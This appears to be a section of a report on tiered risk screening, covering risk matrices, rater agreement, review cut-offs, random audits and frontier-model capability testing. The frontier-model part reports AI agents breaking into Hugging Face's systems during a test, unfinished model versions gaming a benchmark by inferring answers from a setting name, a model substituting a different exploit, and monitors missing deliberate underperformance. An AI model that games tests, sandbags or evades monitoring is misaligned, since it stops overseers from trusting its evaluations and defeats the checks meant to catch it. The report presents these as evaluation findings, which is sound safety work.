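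*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox and his colleagues, based on a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small spills count as negligible, so the first machine gets a medium risk rating and the second a high one. Yet the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

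Better categories cannot remove the problem entirely. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, gives a geometrical reason. If *x* is the consequence, *y* the likelihood and *n* the expected loss, all risks with the same expected loss lie on the curve *xy* = *n*. This curve slopes downwards through several cells of the matrix, but the cells' edges are horizontal and vertical. Some risks in a lower-rated cell will therefore have a greater expected loss than some risks in a neighbouring higher-rated cell.

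Cox's minimum requirement for a matrix was that every red risk should be larger than every green one. A red cell therefore can never share an edge with a green cell, so the matrix needs at least three colours. He also required that small increases in likelihood and consequence should not take a risk straight from green to red, and that risks of equal size should get the same colour as far as possible. Only one three-colour pattern for a 3×3 matrix meets all these conditions, with green in the whole left column and bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow everywhere else.

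Even with that pattern, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green if the three likelihood categories are equally wide, because the bottom row then covers everything up to 33%. Few organisations would want to approve such a system after a short check.

The errors are worst when serious harms are rare and mild ones common. Suppose likelihood and consequence both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. In a matrix like the bank's, every risk rated medium then has a smaller expected loss than every risk rated low, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. Real risks often follow a weaker version of this pattern, because organisations try hardest to prevent the most serious harms.

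Many published risk matrices do not meet even the basic requirements. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined 30 oil-industry papers that recommended and demonstrated matrices, and found that most coloured them inconsistently, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014). They also found that small changes to the category boundaries could reorder the risks. In one example, the top category began at $20 million, so a $20 million loss ranked equally with a $50 billion loss.

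### In defence of matrices, and how to improve them

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had the negative correlation he warned about (−0.81), but the matrix still ranked the real infections correctly, with every medium risk larger than every low one. The researchers could produce a wrong ranking only by adding four artificial cases. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them, and that organisations should not abandon them.

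This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers assigned the severity values themselves, in steps of ten, and then used the same values to calculate the "true" risks. The low category also contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But tiering does not require a perfect ranking. The order of two systems hardly matters if both will get a full review, so the errors to worry about are those at the boundary between a full review and none.

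Numerical ranges make those errors easier to find. People interpret "unlikely" differently, but they can check "fewer than one wrong refusal per 1,000 applications" against later records. Krisper would go further and replace matrices with estimated ranges and simulations of possible losses. That works well for fuel leaks, but a team with a new AI system may have little data on how often it fails, so its simulation would rest on guesses. Others could at least see those guesses and challenge them.

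An override rule can prevent a possible catastrophe from being rated green just because it seems unlikely. For example, an organisation could send any system that might plausibly kill someone to a full review, however unlikely a death seems. The same rule would fix the dilution in a points system such as Canada's. But an override is in effect a fixed rule added to another method, so people can evade it as they would any fixed rule, by describing the system so that death no longer seems plausible.

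Neither remedy stops people from aiming for a better rating. Krisper describes a safety classification for cars in which lowering a borderline score by one class can halve the development work. One of its inputs, exposure to danger, can mean either how often a situation occurs or how long it lasts, and switching between them can change the score. A team could also split one risk into several, because several low risks do not add up to a medium one in a matrix. For example, it could replace "discrimination" with separate entries for age, sex and disability and rate each one low.

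Colour can also distort honest decisions. The Winton Centre in Cambridge found that people prefer reductions that move a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people show this bias most. A manager might therefore spend money turning a yellow risk green when the same money would have reduced a red risk by more.

### How far raters agree

All three methods depend on people giving similar answers about the same system. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that assessors could rate the same hazard in public leisure activities very differently, and that giving them a long time to reflect did not help much. Ball and Watt traced the differences to people's beliefs and worldviews, which more precise definitions are unlikely to change.

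People do not always agree with their own earlier ratings either. In *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment*, ergonomists rated the physical risks of ten work tasks twice. Agreement between their first and second ratings was measured with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.70, depending on the method.

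*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) reports the closest figures for AI regulation. Four raters each sorted 87 requirements of the EU's AI Act into categories, and agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. They agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about which requirements concerned risks specific to AI, which took more expert judgement. The raters classified passages of law, so the figures do not show how well people agree on an actual system's tier. They also had similar professional backgrounds, and the researchers warn that agreement among such people shows consistency more than correctness.

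An organisation can measure agreement on its own systems with little effort by having two people independently score the same 20 or 30 systems and a third compare the results. Differences that leave a system in the same tier can be resolved later. If only one scorer would send a system to full review, the organisation should review it and rewrite the question the scorers answered differently.

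## Setting the cut-off for deeper review and measuring what it misses

People can agree about a system and still all be wrong. An organisation can measure how often its screening goes wrong by comparing the quick results with those of full examinations, as doctors do with diagnostic tests. A screen's *sensitivity* is the share of seriously risky systems that it sends to deeper review. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of all other systems that it sends there. The *base rate* is the share of all systems screened that are seriously risky.

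An organisation has to define "seriously risky" before it can measure any of these. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. One workable definition is a system that the organisation would reject or send back for changes after a sound in-depth assessment.

### One screen at three cut-offs

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 AI systems, of which 50 are seriously risky. Its screen catches 45 of those 50 (90%) and wrongly flags 190 of the other 950 (20%). Reviewers therefore receive 235 systems, fewer than one in five of which are seriously risky. The screen clears the remaining 765, including 5 that are seriously risky.

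If the screen produces a score, the organisation can choose the cut-off at which a system goes to deeper review. The table compares this cut-off with a higher one, which flags fewer systems, and a lower one, which flags more. All the figures are illustrative.

| Cut-off | Risky systems caught | Other systems flagged | Total sent to review | Total cleared | Risky systems cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
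| High | 35 (70%) | 57 (6%) | 92 | 908 | 15 |
| Middle | 45 (90%) | 190 (20%) | 235 | 765 | 5 |
| Low | 49 (98%) | 475 (50%) | 524 | 476 | 1 |

Lowering the cut-off from high to middle takes 143 more reviews and catches 10 more risky systems, or about 14 extra reviews for each one caught. Lowering it from middle to low takes 289 more reviews and catches only 4 more, or about 72 for each.

An organisation can make a poor screen look good by reporting the share of cleared systems that are safe. At the high cut-off that share is 98%, even though the screen misses 15 of the 50 risky systems. Researchers found the same problem in a score from the health-records company Epic that predicts opioid overdose and addiction. According to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*, 99.7% of the patients it rated low-risk had neither outcome within a year. But 2,177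 low-risk patients had at least one of them, compared with 185 high-risk patients, so the score missed most of the patients who had either outcome.

Test results can also mislead when the share of high-risk systems in the test is unrealistic. The classifier in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* got 82% of its high-risk labels right. The test scenarios were written by a language model, and about a quarter of them (86 of 339) were high-risk. If the classifier had the same error rates in an organisation where only 5% of systems are high-risk, about 41% of its high-risk labels would be correct.

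### When a review is worth its cost

The best cut-off depends on what reviews cost and what they prevent. Let *p* be the chance that a system is seriously risky, *L* the loss a review would prevent if the system is seriously risky, and *C* the cost of the review. The organisation pays *C* whatever the review finds, and the review saves *pL* on average. The organisation should therefore escalate a system when *pL* > *C*, which puts the cut-off for *p* at *C*/*L*.

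This is a simple version of a model that Pauker and Kassirer developed for medicine. *The threshold model revisited* explains that they looked for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient have the same expected utility, and recommended treatment above that probability. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* counts a diagnostic test as a kind of treatment, so the reasoning also applies to reviews.

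*L* is usually smaller than the total harm, because reviewers miss things. Suppose a seriously risky system would cause $1.25 million of harm, and a review has an 80% chance of finding and fixing the fault. Reviewing such a system therefore prevents $1 million of harm on average. If a review costs $20,000, including the cost of delaying the system, the organisation should escalate any system with more than a 2% chance of being seriously risky.

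The rule applies to the extra systems that each change of cut-off would add. Of the 143 systems between the high and middle cut-offs, 10 (7%) are risky, which is well above the rate needed to justify reviewing them. Of the 289 between the middle and low cut-offs, only 4 (1.4%) are risky, so the organisation should stop at the middle cut-off. The average for all flagged systems is misleading here. At the low cut-off it is 9%, which seems to justify reviewing them all even though the last 289 reviews cost more than they save.

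A team that has time for only 92 reviews would have to use the high cut-off anyway, but its managers can use the calculation to see the risk they are accepting. The other 143 reviews would cover 10 additional risky systems and, at an 80% success rate, fix about 8 of them.

The threshold falls when harm is irreversible. If a tool wrongly stops benefit payments and complaints expose the fault within a month, the agency can repay people, so an earlier review would have prevented only a month of hardship. A death cannot be undone, and if the organisation values the loss a review would prevent at $50 million, the threshold is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. The average cleared system in the example has a 0.65% chance of being seriously risky, which is above that threshold, so any cleared system that could do that much harm should also get a review. People who would regret failing to prevent a death far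 more than doing an unnecessary review may set the threshold even lower. Developers of frontier models add safety margins to their capability tests for a similar reason.

Often nobody knows *p*, especially for a new kind of system, but a rough range may be enough. If estimates run from 5% to 30% and the threshold is 2%, the system should go to review whichever estimate is right. If they run from 0.5% to 10%, a quick check, such as an hour of testing the software, might settle the question. Otherwise the organisation has to act on either its best estimate or the highest plausible one. Using the highest makes sense for irreversible harm, but doing so for every kind of harm would mean reviewing almost everything new, because people know least about new systems.

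### Losses across stages

Screening and in-depth assessment both miss some risky systems. Suppose an organisation has 50 risky systems and its screen sends 45 of them (90%) to in-depth assessment. If the assessment finds the problem in 80% of those, it catches 36, or 72% of the original 50 (0.9 × 0.8). The screen missed 5 of the remaining 14 and the assessment missed 9, so the organisation would gain more from better assessments than from a better screen.

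In return, it gets fewer false alarms. If the assessment correctly clears 90% of the 190 harmless systems that the screen flagged, only 19 face unnecessary restrictions. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* recommends the same order for disease testing, with a highly sensitive test for everyone, then a more specific, often more expensive one for those who test positive.

The 72% figure assumes that the two stages err independently, but often they do not, because both rely on what the developer told them. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the general formula, which adds a covariance term to the product of the two sensitivities. If the assessment would catch 80% of all 50 risky systems, the two stages together could catch between 70% (if they never miss the same system) and 80% (if the assessment would also miss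 every system the screen misses).

Linked errors therefore slightly *raise* the share of risky systems that two stages in series catch. They are harmful when an organisation relies on one check to correct another. Suppose a second official rechecks every system the first one clears, and either can send a system to review. If they catch 90% and 80% of risky systems independently, together they miss 2%, or 1 of the 50. If the second official reads the same answers and misses every risky system the first missed, together they miss 5, as many as the first would alone. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where a second test with linked errors is less sensitive among people whom the first test cleared.

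To fix this, the second check should use different evidence from the first. If a developer describes a ranking tool as a filing tool, the questionnaire will give the wrong result, and an official who reads only the questionnaire will be misled too. An official who runs the software or talks to the recruiters is more likely to notice that the description is wrong.

California's state government relied solely on agencies' own reports to identify their high-risk automated decision systems. A 2023 law requires its technology department to list these systems. In the first survey, 198 of 204 agencies replied and none reported any, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). "I only know what they report back up to us," the department's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters (2025). Yet according to KPBS's *California admits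 using high-risk AI* (2026), the prison system had used COMPAS, software that scores people in custody, for at least a decade.

The next survey found six high-risk systems in use, including COMPAS. The first survey had missed all of those that agencies were already using at the time, so its sensitivity for them was zero. The department attributed the improvement to closer questioning. But according to its *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), it interviewed the agencies that had reported high-risk systems, and six others withdrew their reports after deciding that their systems did not meet the definition. Such interviews can remove false alarms but cannot find a system at an agency that reported none.

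### What is known about real error rates

No organisation appears to have published the sensitivity or false-positive rate of its own AI screening. The closest figures come from a small experiment in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024), which asked 16 people who worked in AI-related fields to sort eight systems into the risk classes of the draft AI Act, half of them unaided and half with a decision tree. On the four systems with clear answers, participants were right 66% of the time unaided and 72% with the tree, a difference of two answers out of 32. Nearly half of those who used the tree classed software that recognises patients' emotions as limited-risk, when it should have been high-risk. On the four harder systems, people who used the tree agreed with one another barely more often than expected by chance.

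Figures are lacking partly because organisations rarely examine the systems they clear. If reviewers look only at flagged systems, every risky system they find is one the screen had flagged, so the screen appears to miss nothing. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

Doctors can greatly overestimate a test's sensitivity even when they check some of the patients who test negative. In a hypothetical example from *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, 100 of 500 patients have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan was abnormal for 50 of the 55 with cancer, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the biopsied patients were typical of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal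 scans would have cancer, and the scan's sensitivity would be 57%.

### Random audits of cleared systems

An organisation can measure what its screening misses by giving a full assessment to a random sample of the systems it cleared. Border agencies do this with travellers and goods in leakage surveys. In a 2012 survey in New Zealand, described in Scoop's *Passenger biosecurity keeping out high-risk goods*, officers rechecked more than 8,000 air passengers who had passed through airport controls. About 1.1% were still carrying medium- or high-risk goods. The figure was under 0.5% among passengers whom officers had judged low-risk and allowed to skip the x-ray, which was good evidence for screening them less.

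New Zealand later surveyed express freight to test the assumption that it was low-risk, and found that 99.996% of items complied, according to the kiwifruit industry's biosecurity body, KVH. In Australia, the Inspector-General of Biosecurity's *Review report no. 2022-23/03* compares the number of travellers caught breaking the rules with an estimated range for the number missed. An organisation could report the same two figures for its AI systems.

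An audit that finds no risky systems in a sample of cleared ones may still have missed some. If a share *p* of cleared systems is risky, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is about (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so when an audit finds no risky systems, the 95% upper limit on their share is about 3/*n*. Drug-safety researchers use this shortcut, the *rule of three*, for side effects that did not appear in a trial.

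| Cleared systems audited, with no problem found | 95% upper limit | Risky systems that could remain among 765 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | About 46 |
| 100 | 3% | About 23 |
| 300 | 1% | About 8 |

If 23 risky systems remained among the 765, the screen's sensitivity would be 66% instead of 90%. Finding no risky systems in an audit of 100 therefore does not show that the screen works well. If 5 remained, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about half the time.

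A clean audit of 300 would support a much stronger claim. The rule of three is too cautious when the sample is a large part of the whole, and an exact calculation for 300 out of 765 leaves room for at most 5 risky systems. To show that fewer than one cleared system in 1,000 is risky, the organisation would have to review nearly all of them. (The same arithmetic explains why developers of self-driving cars need so many miles to show that fatal crashes are rare.)

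These limits also assume that auditors recognise every risky system they examine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If auditors recognise only 80% of the risky systems they examine, finding none in 100 gives an upper limit of 3.75%, or about 29 systems. Finding one in 100 raises the limit to about 4.7% even if the auditors miss none, but the organisation can then trace which answer let that system through.

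At $20,000 each, 100 audits would cost $2 million, on top of $4.7 million for the 235 ordinary reviews. An organisation can find more missed systems for the same money by sampling most heavily just below the cut-off, where the 289 nearest systems include 4 of the 5 that the screen missed. For US federal agencies, an obvious group to start with is the 110 uses of AI that were presumed high-impact but that agencies decided were not, as counted in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

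Some audits should still go to systems that looked entirely harmless. Black and Baldwin (2012) point out in *When risk-based regulation aims low* that low-risk activities tend to make up most of what a regulator oversees. Even a low error rate among them can therefore mean many missed cases. When the organisation combines the results, it has to weight each group by its true size, or the extra audits near the cut-off will make the screen look worse than it is.

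## Screening frontier models for dangerous capabilities

Companies that develop *frontier models*, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level available, screen them for what they can do as well as for how customers will use them. A bank can put its email assistant in a low tier because it knows what its staff do with it, but millions of people may use the underlying language model for purposes its developer never hears about. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, anyone who gets past its safeguards or steals a copy can have that help.

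A dangerous ability can also cause harm before a model has any customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in 2026, AI agents in one of the company's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Unlike a questionnaire about a CV-ranking tool, a test of a frontier model can itself cause harm, so it needs its own safeguards.

### When to test

Models change constantly and expert tests can take weeks, so developers need rules for when to test. The simplest rule is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model and reduce its risks. It can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission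 can add models below the threshold.

Engineers estimate training compute with the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over, although the extra text would probably make little difference to what it can do.

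A developer knows how much compute was used to train a model before anyone tests it, and a badly designed test cannot lower that figure. But OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning sometimes let it improve models without a major new training run. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no compute threshold, and says the boundary moves with the tools and permissions a model has. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which companies must test their models, but a poor guide to what the tests will find.

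Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, used two other triggers, either of which led to a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic first did a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had assessed comprehensively. One trigger was a gain on automated tests equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The other was six months' worth of further fine-tuning and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The second trigger allowed for models that become more dangerous through many small improvements.

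The right interval between tests is hard to choose. According to its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) originally tested every three months and once finished three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That was a fair reason at the time, but six months is now long for this industry. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July 2026, and eight weeks later it released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which crossed a danger threshold that GPT-5.6 had not.

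Companies may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they choose in advance. These points can depend on time, compute, the stage of development, or a change in who can use the model and with what tools. Signatories carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

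The code also allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged safe. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no known differences likely to increase the risk. Developers therefore do not have to repeat a full assessment for every minor variant. The comparison works only while benchmark scores still reflect differences in capability, because two models that both score 100% will look equally safe even if one is far more capable.

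### Three company frameworks

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the dangerous capabilities of their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). "Misaligned" AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

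| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers tracked | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
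| Cheaper check | A judgement on whether a model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Automated "scalable evaluations" | General benchmarks, then light versions of the danger tests |
| Deeper study | A published report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months, with extra analyses in between | Expert-led "deep dives" | Full danger tests, with expert analysis if a model reaches an alert threshold |
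| Effect of crossing a threshold | Anthropic argues publicly that the remaining risk is justified | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", also during development | Safeguards and a check of the remaining risk |

OpenAI runs its automated tests often because its models change often, and it uses the less frequent deep dives partly to check that those tests measure the right things. This is a good arrangement because an automated test can keep producing scores after it has stopped measuring what it should.

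Google DeepMind has the most explicit testing sequence. It fully tests a new frontier model before the first external release, not counting low-risk releases such as a trial with a few trusted testers. For later versions, staff check the model's size, design and general benchmark scores for signs of a meaningful rise in ability, and may then run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. They repeat the full assessment if the rise could undermine the company's reasons for considering the model safe.

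The company also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. When a model reaches one, experts assess how close it is to the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to a passage from Google's model card quoted by ConductAtlas. If the experts decide that a model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold. That can be the right response if the threshold was too low, but it also lets a developer move a threshold simply because it is inconvenient. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new version overall but objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

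Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed tests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy. Anthropic now says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it publishes its reasoning about overall risk instead.

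The change makes Anthropic's decisions harder for outsiders to check. They could check whether the company had run a comprehensive assessment when a model passed the fourfold mark, but they can hardly check whether it was right to decide that a model is not "significantly more capable". Anthropic replies that a precise test is of little use if it no longer measures the danger. As a separate reason for dropping its unilateral commitments, the company argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

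The companies also disagree about what to look for. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that had the largest consequences for OpenAI in 2026.

### From a perfect score to a Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. No earlier OpenAI model had been rated Critical.

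One of the automated tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns partial credit for progress towards taking control of the program. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

OpenAI questioned this score because Astra could have learned about old flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship, and used two previously unreported flaws.

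Other tests also showed a large jump.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking into software modelled on OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware, run by the security company Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version. This took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

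This evidence does not quite settle whether Astra meets the definition. One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. Irregular's tests found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but they showed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for the lower rating, "High", but it chose the higher one on 1 September. That was the better choice, given how much damage wrongly rating Astra "High" could do.

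In August, before the final decision, OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all uses of the model in which it could operate tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. When it released the model on 3 September, it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

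### Why a low score may not clear a model

A high score on a fresh test is good evidence that a model can do something, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have drawn out its full ability. Researchers call this weak elicitation. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Outsiders may also try harder than the developer did to elicit a capability. Google DeepMind gives this as a reason to test conservatively, except for automated AI research, where it doubts that others will put in much more effort than it does.

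Safety training can hide an ability too. The table shows how Astra did on OpenAI's four tests of whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. For three of the tests, OpenAI set the threshold at about the level of an expert who outscores 80% of their peers. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it used the score that experts' most common answers would get.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
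|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scored well below the threshold on the tacit knowledge test, but it declined to fully answer about 16 of the 60 questions. Counting those as successes raised its score above the threshold. The higher score is an upper bound, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong. OpenAI used the upper bound, counted three of the four tests as above the threshold, and kept Astra at High for biology as a precaution.

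For the more dangerous Critical level, OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse. This version does not always score higher than the ordinary one. In a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, so OpenAI reported 0.40. Both scores were below the threshold of 0.60.

Some tests stop being useful because models get too good at them. OpenAI retired two older cybersecurity tests for this reason and may retire two of the four biology tests above. It then has to write harder tests, and nobody knows at first what score on them would be worrying. OpenAI set its new Critical thresholds for biology through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, which it says was difficult. Astra crossed none of these thresholds, but that result is less reassuring because the thresholds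 are partly guesses.

A test can also be faulty. On a test of predicting which proteins will bind, Astra scored 0%, while the less capable Sol had scored 7.6%. Some unfinished versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers to each question from the name of a setting in the test software. OpenAI is retiring that test as well.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform deliberately, the company's monitors did not detect this. OpenAI therefore cannot rely on them to catch a model that underperforms on its own, though the result does not show that Astra does so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on such underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks, and Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

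A second stage of testing may not help much here, because the model could deliberately underperform in both stages. Developers also need evidence from outside the tests, such as how much real work the model does for their own researchers. Google DeepMind already uses information about its own progress when it assesses automated AI research.

### Safety margins and the benefit of the doubt

One response to these problems is to set an alert below the dangerous level, leaving a safety buffer. Suppose a score of 60 on some test would be dangerous, scores rise by four points a month, and the developer tests every six months. The developer should set the alert at 36, because scores could rise by 24 points before the next test. If progress doubles to eight points a month, the developer has to lower the alert to 12 or test every three months. Google DeepMind says it may do either if its safety buffer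 becomes too small.

The calculation assumes that progress is steady enough to predict. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but the company found that it could not confidently predict with its methods how much ability such an increase would add. Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, while its predecessor broke into only one, and few margins based on earlier progress would have covered that increase.

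Another reply is to treat a threshold as crossed unless the developer can rule that out. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer safeguards, as Australia's rule of choosing the higher rating does. It also fits the escalation rule, under which even a small chance of irreversible harm justifies a review.

The precaution can disrupt ordinary users' work. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. The precaution can also put nearly every new model in the same high tier, in which case screening saves no effort. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High for both cybersecurity and biology. Google DeepMind has added "tracked" levels below some of its critical ones, which gives it more room to distinguish between models.

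OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests a way to limit the burden of presuming that a model is dangerous. OpenAI imposed safeguards as soon as it could not rule out the Critical rating, then took less than four weeks to gather the evidence it needed to decide whether the rating applied. Such a presumption is much easier to accept if the developer has to confirm or withdraw it within a fixed time.

### Government access before release

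In 2026 the US government began to take part in these decisions. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

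Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, the company first released the models only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Early access could provide the independent check that company screening lacks, especially if officials know about threats that developers don't. It is hard to tell whether it does, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information on its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders can't judge which tests the government runs or what result would delay a release. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, object that trade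 policy and companies' own disclosures governed the suspension and return of models that summer, and that no independent evaluator could contest the decisions.

### Measuring what the tests cover

Williams and Scurrell also propose a way to see what a developer has left untested. They list risks in a matrix and define coverage as the share of cells that have a test, a baseline to compare results with, and a threshold for escalation. Regulators, customers and insurers could then compare developers by a single number.

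Their matrix, published in October 2026, focuses more on users than on dangerous capabilities. It covers six life stages, from early childhood to old age, and five factors that affect how easily a system's behaviour turns into harm, such as a person's self-control or authority to act on what the system tells them. They argue that developers test mainly with a typical adult in mind. Four of the five factors are elevated in people over 65, more than at any other age, yet no protections are designed specifically for this group. The researchers describe the factors as hypotheses that still need testing.

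The idea could also work for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's four biology tests for the High level would count as covered, since each has an expert baseline and a threshold. Its cybersecurity tests for Astra might not count, because the text of the system card compares Astra's scores with Sol's but gives no score that would trigger escalation. That left the decision to the experts.

The number is easy to inflate, however. The researchers mark 15 of the matrix's 30 combinations of life stage and factor as elevated. A developer with complete arrangements for 12 of those 15 could report 80% coverage or 40%, depending on which total it used. A cell also counts as covered even if its test is bad. ExploitBench would still fill its cell after Astra's perfect score, although it could no longer detect a more capable model. A regulator that adopted the measure would need to set the list of cells itself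 and stop giving credit for tests that the newest models have saturated.

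## Carrying out an in-depth assessment

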